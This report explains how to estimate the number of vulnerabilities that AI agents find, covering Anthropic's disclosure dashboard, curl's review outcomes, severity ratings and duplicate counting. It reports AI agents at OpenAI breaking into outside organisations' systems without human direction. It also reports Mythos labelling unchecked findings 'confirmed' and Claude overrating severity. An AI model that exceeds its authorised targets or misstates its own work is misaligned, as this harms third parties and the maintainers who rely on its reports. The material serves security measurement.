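# Estimating how many vulnerabilities autonomous AI agents find, from operational data and overlap with human findings

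## What is being estimated, and from which records

A vulnerability-finding agent is a program, built on a large language model, that examines software for flaws an attacker could use and writes up the ones it finds. Companies and researchers have run such agents on real software since 2024. By November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had logged 37,966 possible flaws in open-source code over twelve months. Such figures come from operational data, the records people keep while running a real programme of searching and reporting, without a control group. These programmes exist to make software safer, and measurement is at best a by-product. Anyone estimating how much an agent has found therefore has to decide what to count, and then work out what the surviving records can support.

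### Vulnerabilities, reports and CVE numbers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to break a security rule. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of such flaws, define vulnerabilities by harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone reads, alters or shuts down something they should have no power over. A mail server has a vulnerability if a stranger can crash it by sending one odd message, but a photo viewer that crashes when its owner drags the window too fast has only a bug, even if the same programming mistake causes both crashes.

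Finders often mistake ordinary bugs for vulnerabilities. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, most of the bugs that people send to the kernel's security team are ordinary ones. VulnCheck, a security firm, recounts the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the download tool curl, with five findings from Anthropic's Mythos model. Three were false, one was a real bug with no security effect, and one was a vulnerability. The total for that search is therefore five if it includes every finding, two if it includes only real bugs, and one if it includes only vulnerabilities. A finding that nobody but the agent has checked is a candidate. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability when a named reviewer, firm or maintainer judges it to be one.

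The finder usually reports a flaw privately, sending the maintainer a description, the affected version and an input that triggers it. The maintainer checks and ranks the report (triage), writes a fix and releases it. Both sides normally keep the flaw secret until the release. This embargo commonly lasts up to 90 days, though practice varies a good deal. The kernel's developers will hold back a finished fix for seven days, or fourteen in exceptional cases. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets targets of 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Estimates based on public records can therefore miss recent findings. Under a 90-day rule, a public list read on 1 November may lack anything reported since 3 August.

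A flaw that is public, or soon will be, may also receive a CVE number. The organisation that assigns the number, often the vendor itself, should give separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently and a single number to two flaws it cannot tell apart. Products that share the same vulnerable code share a number. A CVE count can be lower than the number of flaws because assignment is recommended but not required. The kernel's security team neither assigns CVEs nor requires them, and some maintainers release fixes without an advisory. Errors can also make the count higher than the number of flaws. One memory flaw that Anthropic's Claude found in the wolfSSL encryption library has two CVE numbers.

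### From fuzzing to agents

Automated searching for vulnerabilities is much older than language models. The main method is fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of malformed input and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which fuzzes open-source software, helped maintainers fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in eight years. In 2016 DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for systems that found and patched flaws by themselves. Language models were first used to improve fuzzing. In 2024 Google reported 26 vulnerabilities found with AI-written or AI-improved fuzz targets, the small programs that direct test input into a particular piece of code. One of the flaws had probably been in the OpenSSL encryption library for two decades. Models were later used for more of the search itself. Systems in the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber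 Challenge found 18 previously unknown flaws in production software. In *SoK*, a survey of the published evidence, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) conclude that by October 2025 agents could discover, validate and patch real vulnerabilities without human intervention. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

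### What an agent does, and what "autonomous" covers

For example, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* how their group at Arizona State University searched XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems. They wrote prompts that paired modules with classes of flaw, so one run might look for buffer overflows in one part of the code. In their general workflow, the agent first reads around its target to learn where outside input enters, then forms a hypothesis.

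In XNU, one such hypothesis concerned recvmsg_x, a function that collects several network messages at once. According to a comment in the code, the function should reuse an existing buffer if it was large enough, but the condition below the comment reused the buffer when it was too small. The group's harness (the software that gives a model its tools and assignments and checks its output) tested candidates like this one on a version of the kernel that flags illegal memory access. The flaw was real, and any unprivileged program could trigger it. It had shipped with macOS from September 2023 until March 2026. A typical write-up from such a search lists the affected lines, a working test case and perhaps a suggested patch.

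People chose the modules and the bug classes in that search. This is normal, and "autonomous" often describes only the work between the assignment and the write-up. Lbath and colleagues grade autonomy from A0 to A5, on a scale modelled on the levels of driving automation. At A3 a person still prepares each target or steps in when the agent gets stuck. At A4 the agent completes the task on a given target without intervention, even if a person checks the results afterwards. XBOW, a commercial agent, reached A4 in June 2025 although its maker's staff had reviewed the reports before submitting them. The agent picks its own targets only at A5. The A5 cases on record are incidents, not search programmes. In July 2026 agents under evaluation at OpenAI targeted other organisations' systems without human direction and broke into them through previously unknown flaws.

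People can still have a lot of work to do after agents search for vulnerabilities. When Bajaj and colleagues ran agents on Windows drivers, most hypotheses were false and a person had to sort them. On about 25 web applications, the agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a test case they had already run. Another round of automated triage removed half of these, and people who reviewed the rest by hand still found many false positives. During the firmware work, an agent asked the researchers to buy a Bluetooth sniffer because it could not test its idea without one.

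The number of confirmed vulnerabilities depends on both the agent and its reviewers. Where reviewers are the bottleneck, as Anthropic reports of its own programme, the count may depend more on the number of reviewers than on the agent's ability.

### Yield, discovery rate and net yield

An agent's yield is the number of distinct confirmed vulnerabilities it produces in a stated scope and period. Suppose an agent spends ten days and $20,000 on a popular image library and reports 60 candidates. Reviewers judge 48 of them real, but eight of the 48 describe a flaw that another of the agent's reports already covers, so the yield is 40.

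The discovery rate is the yield divided by a measure of effort, and it means very little unless that measure is stated. The rate might be four vulnerabilities a day, or one per $500. Including another $20,000 for the reviewers would double the cost per vulnerability to $1,000.

Net yield is the part of the yield that nobody else would have found within a stated time. The image library's maintainers fuzz it, and other groups run similar agents on it. If other people would have found 34 of the 40 flaws within 180 days without this agent, the net yield is six. In a second case, the same agent gets the same time and money to search the firmware of a valve controller that hardly anyone studies.

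| | Image library | Valve controller |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 60 | 12 |
| Judged real | 48 | 9 |
| Yield (distinct) | 40 | 8 |
| Discovery rate, per day | 4 | 0.8 |
| Others would find within 180 days | 34 | 1 |
| Net yield at 180 days | 6 | 7 |

The image library had five times the yield of the other target but a slightly lower net yield. Net yield also depends on the time limit. If others would have found only 15 of the library's 40 flaws within 30 days, its net yield is 25 at 30 days and six at 180 days. A maintainer planning next month's workload needs the yield, while someone deciding whether the agent was worth paying for needs the net yield and its time limit.

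The 34 is an assumed number, and no real record contains its equivalent. Some evidence does bear on how far yield and net yield can differ. Embargoes rest on the assumption that discovery is scarce, and Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that supports it, in which outsiders rediscovered only about 5.7% of privately held unknown flaws each year. But kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026) reported that different groups were sending in the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. The kernel's developers now tell anyone who found a bug with AI help to treat it as public, because several researchers keep finding such bugs at once, "often on the same day". Lbath and colleagues add that in October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks.

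This evidence doesn't establish a rate, because the kernel is among the most heavily searched codebases and maintainers are more likely to notice a collision than a flaw only one group found. It does weaken the case for inferring a bug's net yield from its age. Bajaj and colleagues found a flaw in the kernel's networking code that had gone undetected through more than four years of continuous fuzzing and repeated review. That history is good evidence that the older methods would have kept missing the flaw for a while, but much weaker evidence that nobody else with a similar agent would have found it by the summer.

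### The records and their gaps

Agent logs are the most direct record of the search. They can include the effort spent, in hours, tokens and files opened, which later records mostly lack. They cannot show whether a hypothesis was right, and they are incomplete even as a record of the search. Bajaj and colleagues warn that an agent may come up with ten hypotheses and drop some without testing them, perhaps because of an outdated document in the repository, and that the user may never learn that one of those dropped was a critical flaw. Outsiders can seldom read these logs.

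A triage queue adds reviewers' verdicts, but only on the candidates they reached. If they review the most severe-looking candidates first, the share they judge real (the true positive rate) may not hold for the rest. A disclosure ledger is the finder's own list of what it has reported or plans to report, and embargoes keep much of its content hidden. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) documents a ledger in which an entry contains only a date and a cryptographic fingerprint until the maintainer has the report, and the project's name appears only when the disclosure window closes.

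Maintainers keep bug trackers that record what they fixed and when. The trackers list vulnerabilities among ordinary bugs, often without labelling them and usually without naming the tool that found them. Some of the background never becomes public. For example, the kernel's security team will not publish the original report, the discussion or the reporter's identity without permission, even after the embargo ends.

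Bounty platforms, where companies pay for vulnerability reports, have the advantage that the recipient judges whether a report is genuine. The largest known set of reports from an agent is the 1,060 that XBOW submitted on the platform HackerOne up to June 2025. Recipients had closed 886 of these and judged 72% of the closed reports genuine. They had fixed 130. These data cover only organisations that run a programme on the platform, and only the flaws that the programme's rules allow.

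Outsiders tend to start with CVE entries because they are public and fairly uniform. The entries cover only published flaws and don't record search effort or searches that found nothing. According to Lbath and colleagues, fewer than 3% of entries from 2026 name an AI system as the finder.

None of the six kinds of record includes the flaws the agent missed. Lbath and colleagues grade systems by the share of delivered results that prove valid, because a reviewer can check every delivered result but nobody has a list of the flaws that remain in real software.

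### What a controlled experiment would add

Suppose a company splits 40 comparable modules at random, runs the agent on 20 of them, and leaves the other 20 to its usual methods and to outside researchers. After six months, people and the agent together have found 30 vulnerabilities in the agent's half, and people alone have found 18 in the other half. The difference of 12 is an estimate of the agent's net yield at six months. The estimate is valid only if the researchers did not shift their effort towards the modules the agent was not covering, and with so few modules, chance could account for a good part of the difference. Even with these limits, the experiment estimates net yield more directly than operational data can.

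A cheaper design runs an older model, or a fuzzer, on the same code with the same budget. Several companies praised Mythos Preview for what it found in their systems, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, has pointed out that their accounts do not rule out that earlier models could have found the same things.

Working programmes have reasons to skip these controls. Leaving half the code unsearched leaves users exposed to flaws the operator could have found, and few security teams would defend that choice after a break-in. Operators also pick targets for their importance rather than their comparability. A control run gives scarce reviewers a second set of candidates to read.

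Researchers sometimes build a substitute list from known flaws. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge planted vulnerabilities in open-source projects, so they had a complete set to score against, though planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Bajaj and colleagues used flaws that arose more naturally. They took 24 C libraries that agents had rewritten in Rust and had an agent search the new versions for old flaws that had reappeared. A single pass found several per library on average. But they had given the agent the details of the old flaws beforehand, so the result shows how often such flaws return and doesn't show how many an agent would find without those details.

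## Following findings from first report to fix

Anthropic's dashboard is the most detailed public record of what happens to an agent's findings after the search. It covers the company's scans of open-source software and gives a count for each stage, from candidates the model flags as possible vulnerabilities to released fixes. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic had 37,966 candidates, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 1.7%. An estimate of the agent's yield has to come from the stages between these two counts, and Anthropic defines several of those stages in ways that are not obvious.

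### The stages and their definitions

Anthropic counts every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a Claude model produces as a candidate. Six outside security firms take some of these candidates, try to reproduce each one, judge whether it is real and how severe it is, and write a report for the maintainer. Anthropic also sends some candidates straight to maintainers without this check, sometimes because the maintainers asked for everything.

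The table compares the November counts with those of 22 May, when the dashboard opened. Most of the May figures appear in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The split of the May reports by route comes from Patrick Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026), one of several critiques he has written for VulnCheck.

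| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| of which after outside review | 467 | 1,862 |
| of which without it | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Advisories | 88 | 733 |

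Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports came through the firms. The other 3,225 skipped outside review, and Anthropic warns that they may contain false positives. The 5,087 are therefore not simply the 6,009 valid findings minus a small loss. Anthropic nevertheless describes all 5,087 as vulnerabilities it has "disclosed", meaning that it has told the maintainer privately.

Subtracting 1,862 from 6,009 leaves 4,147 findings that the firms judged valid but that had not gone to maintainers by that route. Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Others may never need a report, because "valid" findings include duplicates and "won't fix" findings under the glossary's definition of the true positive rate. A "won't fix" finding is a real bug that the maintainer is unlikely to address, perhaps because the affected code is hard to reach. Anthropic says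 it includes both categories because it relies on the firms for this count and learns what maintainers think only later. It adds that a firm may sometimes get a verdict wrong.

Suppose a firm reviews ten candidates. One is a false positive, two describe the same overflow, and one is a real flaw in a test tool that the maintainer won't fix. The true positive rate is 90%, but the ten candidates contain only eight distinct bugs, of which the maintainer will fix seven.

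The advisories can outnumber the patches because a finding can have a CVE record or a GitHub advisory before it has a patch. The November figure of 733 adds 230 CVE records to 503 GitHub Security Advisories, the notices that projects publish on the code-hosting site GitHub. A finding that has both is counted twice. If every finding with a CVE record also has a GitHub advisory, the 733 identifiers belong to about 503 findings. Anthropic's May figure of 88 was the number of patched findings with at least one identifier, so the apparent rise from 88 to 733 compares a number of findings with a number of identifiers.

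The number of projects scanned is easy to confuse with the number that received reports. Help Net Security describes the 23,019 candidates in May as the result of pointing the model at 281 projects, but 281 is the number that had received reports. Anthropic's own update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), puts the number scanned at more than 1,000. The model therefore produced at most 23 candidates per project, rather than the 82 implied by the smaller number.

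### Choosing a stage

The best starting point for estimating an agent's yield is the number of findings that the outside firms judged valid, minus duplicates. The candidate count depends heavily on how readily the model records a possible flaw, so an operator could double it by lowering that threshold without finding any more real flaws. The number of reports is useful for estimating how much maintainers have to read, but it mixes checked and unchecked findings.

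Patches are stronger evidence than a firm's verdict because a maintainer took the trouble to change the code. Anthropic calls them the more reliable measure of impact, and they are the right count for measuring how much users have benefited. But they undercount what the agent found, since they also depend on how much time maintainers have. Advisories depend on whether a maintainer chooses to publish one.

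A fair summary of the November result includes the date and the number reviewed, as in "As of November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 valid, including duplicates." Dividing 629 patches by 6,009 valid findings gives 10.5%, but this isn't the share of valid findings that maintainers have fixed, because some patches may fix bugs from direct reports that no firm reviewed.

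### The candidates that the firms have not reviewed

The firms have judged 6,009 candidates valid and have not reviewed another 31,590. The total number of valid candidates is therefore between 6,009, if none of the unreviewed ones is real, and 37,599, if all of them are. The dashboard data can't narrow this more than sixfold range without an assumption about the unreviewed candidates. The minimum number of distinct vulnerabilities is lower than 6,009, because that figure includes duplicates.

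The firms did not review a random selection of the 37,966 candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look high or critical in severity. Multiplying all the candidates by 94.2%, which gives about 35,800, is therefore not a reasonable way to estimate the total.

The May figures show how strong that preference was. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates, about 27%, high or critical. Reviewers had made roughly 1,900 assessments, and 1,752 of them, about 92%, were of candidates in this group. Only about 150 were of the other 16,817 candidates. Echo, the supply-chain security company whose analysis Help Net Security reports, warned that the 90.8% rate might describe little beyond the best candidates.

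The unreviewed candidates may be no less likely to be valid, though. Subtracting the severe-rated findings from the May totals suggests that about 139 of the 148 remaining reviews (94%) ended in a valid verdict. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's own staff made a few of the 1,752 assessments. The 148 reviews also cover less than 1% of the lower-rated candidates, and Anthropic has not explained how those 148 were chosen. The reviewed group is unrepresentative in severity, but the figures don't show how much, or even in which direction, this distorts the true positive rate.

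A random sample would settle much of this. Suppose Anthropic drew 300 of the 31,590 at random and the firms judged 210 of them valid. That is 70%, with a margin of error of about five percentage points at 95% confidence. The total would then lie between roughly 26,500 and 29,800. This would take little extra work, since 300 reviews is less than 5% of the number the firms have already completed. Drawing a separate sample at each severity level would also show whether the low-rated candidates are less likely to be valid.

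### The projection of 3,900 severe vulnerabilities

In May, Anthropic made a projection of this kind for severe flaws. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates rated severe. They found that 1,587 were real and judged 1,094 of those, or 62.4% of the 1,752 assessed, to be high or critical. Applying that share to all 6,202 gives about 3,870, and Anthropic wrote that the model was on track to have surfaced "nearly 3,900" severe vulnerabilities even if it found nothing more.

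The company chose the right percentage, because using the 90.6% that were real at any severity would have given about 5,600 and counted hundreds of overrated bugs as severe. Restricting the sum to severe-rated candidates also removes the most obvious difference between the reviewed group and the rest. But the calculation assumes that the 4,450 unassessed candidates are as likely to be severe vulnerabilities as the assessed ones. The total could be anywhere from 1,094, if none of them is, to 5,544, if all are. If reviewers confirmed them at half the earlier rate, it would be about 2,480.

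The projection also leaves out candidates that the model rated medium or low but a reviewer would have rated higher. The 5,544 is therefore a maximum only for the candidates the model rated severe, and the number of severe flaws among all 23,019 candidates could be higher.

### Who decides that a flaw is severe

Severity ratings differ a good deal between assessors. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

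Both percentages describe the same findings, so they are good evidence that Claude overrated those findings. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the programme, because in September maintainers had rated only a small part of all the findings, typically in published advisories. Claude also rates each finding before anyone has told it how the project judges severity.

Help Net Security reports that review changed the model's severity ratings for 14 of the first 27 findings with CVE numbers, lowering 13 of them, and that only one of its eight critical ratings survived. In two of the 27 cases, the model missed how much access an attacker would already need. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a system for running long business processes, as critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would need a privileged internal credential. It also rated a flaw in MinIO,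 a storage server, as critical, though exploiting it required the root credential of an existing cluster and allowed only reading. An outside firm rated that flaw high, and MinIO settled on medium. Source code contains little information about who holds which credentials in a real installation, so a model that is better at finding bugs could still get these ratings wrong.

Anthropic's own comparison looks far more favourable. On the November dashboard, Claude and the outside firms gave the same severity to 88.0% of 1,868 findings. The firms put 75.5% in the top two categories, close to Claude's 76.6%.

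The November table covers only firm-reviewed findings in Anthropic's disclosure ledger. It includes just 57 findings that Claude rated high or critical and a firm lowered to medium or low, but reviewers had already lowered 493 real findings this way by May (1,587 minus 1,094). Unless reviewers later raised most of those ratings again, most of the downgraded findings must be missing from the table. This is probably because Anthropic reports severe findings first, so downgraded findings wait longer to be reported. The 88.0% therefore probably overstates how often the firms agree with Claude.

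Garrity also complained in June that Anthropic publishes no metrics from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which builds a score from separate judgements, such as whether an attacker needs a login. The objection is sound because Anthropic's glossary defines severity only as the assessor's rating of impact, so an outsider cannot tell whether Claude, the firms and the maintainers disagree about the flaws or are using different scales. An estimate of severe vulnerabilities should name the assessor, and the maintainer's rating is the best one to use when available.

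### What curl's maintainers accepted

The firms decide whether a bug is real, and maintainers decide whether it is a vulnerability in their own software. Daniel Stenberg has published curl's decisions for years. In the best-known case, which he recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), the report from Mythos labelled all five of its findings "confirmed" before anyone on the curl team had seen them. The team spent several hours reviewing them and accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. Three others were false positives that described shortcomings curl's documentation already covers.

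Five findings is a small sample, but chance alone can't explain the gap between one acceptance and a 94.2% true positive rate. If each finding independently had a 94.2% chance of being accepted, one or none out of five would be accepted less than once in 10,000 searches. The two figures measure different things, because the five findings had not been through Anthropic's outside review and curl applied a stricter standard than the firms do. Curl's code was also unusually clean. Other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes there in the preceding eight to ten months, and Stenberg points out that the first tools had the easier bugs to find. The same Mythos report was more accurate about bugs in general, describing about twenty in all with hardly any false positives.

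A human-led review soon afterwards had a similar result. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI, presumably using its models, and reported 22 issues. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote that the curl team was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

By November curl had received 45 more vulnerability reports from Anthropic. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Stenberg had reviewed 34 of them, rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The other nine have no stated outcome, so the accepted share of the 34 is between 18% and 44%. Garrity links these reports to OSS Scanner, a free Anthropic service that sends findings to maintainers without human review, so they are among the few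 public clues to the quality of the unreviewed findings.

If curl's share held for all 31,590 unreviewed candidates, the programme's total would be between about 11,600 and 19,900, far below the 35,800 that the firms' rate implies. This range shows how much the assumption matters, but it is a poor estimate of the total. Few projects have had as much scrutiny as curl, so the share elsewhere may well be higher.

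The share of reports to curl, from all senders, that were confirmed as vulnerabilities fell in 2025 and had recovered by April 2026. Between 2019, when the project began paying for reports, and October 2024, the team confirmed 15.4% as vulnerabilities, judged 19.4% to be ordinary bugs and rejected 65.3% as neither (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). By early July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine, and around 20% were what Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, calls AI slop, meaning worthless reports that people had generated with a model. In April 2026, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the confirmed share back at 15–16%, with about twice as many reports arriving as in 2025 and almost all of them using AI to some degree.

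The number of confirmed vulnerabilities rose much more than the confirmed share of reports. In mid-2025 the project was receiving about two reports a week, and a 5% share of those is one vulnerability every ten weeks. By late spring 2026 Stenberg was counting more than one report a day. If the April share still applied, that was at least one vulnerability a week, ten times the mid-2025 rate, although the confirmed share had only returned to its 2024 level.

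Better models are one explanation for the recovery, but the incentives for reporting also changed. Curl stopped paying bounties at the start of February 2026, after the worst of the slop, and returned to HackerOne in March. People who had sent worthless reports for money had less reason to continue. The confirmed share depends on who is reporting as well as what their tools can do.

Sources disagree about how typical curl is. Michiel Prins, a co-founder of HackerOne, said in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026) that curl's experience differed from that of many other programmes because open-source projects often have small teams and little filtering before a report reaches them. But when Stenberg asked other open-source maintainers in April, people from more than 25 projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they too were seeing more reports of higher quality. His poll,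 which he called unscientific, supports the general direction of the change but does not justify applying curl's percentages to other projects.

### VulnCheck's objections to the ledger

More broadly, Garrity complains that Anthropic's published figures don't match. In September the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's rules could explain a temporary gap. The ledger omits a finding's details until its disclosure window closes, normally 45 days after a patch under the policy at the time. A finding could therefore count as patched on the dashboard while its ledger entry still showed only that a report had been sent.

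By 2 November, all 421 of those patches were more than 45 days old, but the ledger still marked only 217 findings as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Garrity, 2026). A 45-day delay cannot explain that gap, so either Anthropic kept about half of the older windows open well beyond the usual time, or its ledger was out of date. The dashboard's count had reached 629 by then, so anyone using the ledger to count fixes would get about a third of the dashboard's figure.

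Garrity also found lists of identifiers that disagreed. The separate CVE list had 70 entries while the main ledger had 82, and the list of GitHub advisories had 49 while the ledger had 77. Anthropic's definitions don't explain these differences, so his criticism is valid. But it concerns only a few dozen identifiers and matters little for estimating how many vulnerabilities the model found. Garrity also suspects that an AI system maintains the ledger with too little supervision, but this is a guess.

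His argument for questioning the true positive rate was weaker. He pointed out that the September ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones (202). But a duplicate of a real bug counts as a true positive under the published definition, and Anthropic may withdraw an entry only because someone edited its details, which gives it a new fingerprint. The number of fixes also depends on how fast maintainers work. The comparison therefore can't show that the firms approved false findings.

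The withdrawals leave some doubt because outsiders can't see why most of them happened. There were 419 by November. In the worst case, the firms had wrongly judged all of these findings valid, and the rate would fall from 94.2% to 87.7%. That drop would matter, but most of the reviewed findings would still be valid.

Garrity's question about why the rate rose is harder to answer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) reports that by 26 August the firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates and confirmed 4,576, or 91.4%. Over the next ten weeks, the number reviewed rose by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433. The firms cannot have confirmed more new candidates than they reviewed, and confirming all 1,368 would have raised the overall rate only to 93.2%.

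At least 65 of the additional confirmations must therefore come from something other than new reviews. The firms may have reversed some earlier rejections, or Anthropic may have dropped or reclassified old entries. In its notes on the November update, Anthropic says it removed duplicates from the totals for reported findings, but it mentions no change to the reviewed or confirmed counts. Until Anthropic explains the difference, the rise from 91.4% to 94.2% isn't good evidence that the model became more accurate.

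### Why recent findings look unpatched

When most reports are new, most will lack a fix, even if maintainers work quickly. Suppose maintainers fix 20% of reports within 30 days, 50% within 60 days and 80% within 90 days. An agent sends one batch of reports at the start of each month, and an analyst counts the fixes on 1 November. The middle columns show the results for an agent that sends 100 reports every month, and the last two show the results for an agent that doubles its output each month.

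| Batch sent | Steady: reports | Steady: fixed | Doubling: reports | Doubling: fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| 1 September | 100 | 50 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 October | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| 1 November | 100 | 0 | 800 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 150 (38%) | 1,500 | 260 (17%) |

Maintainers are equally fast with both agents' reports, and the reports are equally good. The second agent has a lower share of fixes only because more of its reports are new. Comparing batches at the same age avoids this error. Both agents' August batches had an 80% fix rate 90 days after sending, and the later batches have not yet reached that age.

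Anthropic's programme had reported 1,596 findings by 22 May and 5,087 by 2 November. Dividing 629 patches by 5,087 reports gives 12.4%, but this counts a report from the last week of October the same as one from April, which has had months longer to be fixed. The ledger contains entries from 31 October, two days before the count.

The public totals give a rough upper limit on the share of older reports that were fixed. Even if all 629 patches fixed findings reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed 39% of those 1,596 findings in more than five months. The share would be somewhat higher if many of the 1,596 later proved to be duplicates, but many old reports would still have no known fix, so recency is only part of the explanation.

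Some of those reports will never lead to a patch. Anthropic sent more than two-thirds of the 1,596 without outside review, and these may include false positives. Maintainers will also decline to fix some of the real bugs. The count omits some fixes, too. When a maintainer releases a patch without an advisory, Anthropic has to look for it, and it expects to miss some. It also excludes fixes made before it sent the report.

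Many maintainers are also short of time. Several have told Anthropic that they are at capacity, and some have asked it to send reports more slowly. In July 2026, curl accepted vulnerability reports only from customers with paid support, so anyone else who found a flaw on 1 July had to wait until 3 August before the team would look at it. In November, Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's high- and critical-severity reports were still undisclosed more than 90 days after it had filed them.

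The same error affects average repair times in the opposite direction, making repairs look faster than they are. In May, Anthropic wrote that a severe bug from Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. Maintainers had then patched 75 of the 530 severe bugs reported to them. The average could include only patched bugs, so slow repairs still under way could not raise it. A better measure would be how long maintainers took to patch half of all the severe bugs reported in a given month, counting those still unpatched.

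Comparisons over time will need another adjustment from January 2027. For new reports, Anthropic will shorten its main disclosure deadlines and cut its usual wait between a patch and the full technical details from 45 days to 30. Reports already open will keep the old terms, and the new deadlines won't apply to findings without human review. More findings will become public sooner after a report, so the public record may grow faster in early 2027 even if agents find vulnerabilities and maintainers fix them at the same pace.

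## Deciding when two reports describe the same bug

An estimate of how many vulnerabilities an agent finds has to leave out duplicates, so someone must decide when two reports describe the same bug. The wording of the reports is rarely enough to decide this. Two reports of the same bug may point to different files, one to the line where the program crashes and the other to the line that let the bad value in. Reports can also name the same file and type of flaw but describe different bugs.

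### Four ways to count

Suppose an image library has a function that reads a picture's width but doesn't reject absurdly large values. The PNG and GIF decoders use this function. The TIFF decoder has an unrelated mistake, a missing check on its colour table. An agent files four reports.

| Report | Where the program crashes | Code the report blames | Underlying mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PNG copying loop | PNG decoder | Unchecked width |
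| B | Memory clean-up, after the PNG loop has done its damage | PNG decoder | Unchecked width |
| C | GIF copying loop | GIF decoder | Unchecked width |
| D | TIFF colour lookup | TIFF decoder | Unchecked colour number |

These are four crashes, three locations and two root causes. If the maintainer repairs both mistakes in one commit (a single recorded change to the code), there is only one fix.

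An engineer choosing which test cases to keep needs the number of crashes, a manager assigning reports to each decoder's maintainers needs the locations, and someone planning releases needs the number of fixes. An agent's yield is best measured in root causes, because that number doesn't rise when the agent reports the same mistake again or fall when a maintainer combines two repairs.

Two flaws usually count as separate root causes if someone could fix one and leave the other in place, which is also the test for giving them separate CVE numbers. Under the CVE Program's rules, an integer overflow and a buffer overflow that happens only after it count as one vulnerability, even though the code contains two errors.

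People can still disagree, because most flaws have more than one possible fix. The image library's maintainer could check the width once in the shared function or separately in each decoder. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) describes a case from a production system, called Conduit in the paper, that passes requests to AI providers. A caller could redirect a request, with its credentials attached, to a host they chose. An old route skipped validation, the checks covered only one spelling of a field, an empty list of trusted hosts let local addresses through, and the program followed redirects automatically. The paper treats these as one root cause, the lack of a single check on the final address, although its recommended repair has four parts. Another reviewer could reasonably have counted four flaws. An estimate should state its counting rule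 and apply it to every report.

### Crash stacks

The oldest automatic method compares crashes. When a program crashes, its stack lists the function that failed, the one that called it, and so on back to the start. Fuzzing tools turn the top few entries, often three to five, into a short code called a stack hash and treat crashes with the same hash as one bug.

The method can overcount or undercount bugs. If two menu commands call the same faulty function, a hash of the top three entries may be the same for both crashes, while a hash of the top five includes the menu commands and differs, so the bug is counted twice. If two callers each pass a different bad value to the same correct function, it may crash with the same top entries both times, so two bugs are counted as one.

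In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), Klees and colleagues measured the error from stack hashing on cxxfilt, a tool that makes a compiler's encoded names readable. They found 595 stack hashes for nine bugs, about 66 times the true count. The error varied widely between bugs, and one bug had a single hash for all 568 of its crashing inputs. Another common method, which counts inputs as different if they run different parts of the code, counted 57,044 different inputs for the same nine bugs.

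*FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for tools that fuzz device firmware, contains an example of each error. In one, a hardware interrupt arrived at a different moment, so the program had entered one more function and the same bug produced a second call stack. In the other, two different buffers overflowed into the same variable, and the comparison counted the two bugs as one.

Stack hashing also overcounts bugs when agents produce the crashes. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), several models triggered defects that another model had triggered, and in 15 of 38 cases the stack was different. Stack hashing would have counted those 15 as new bugs.

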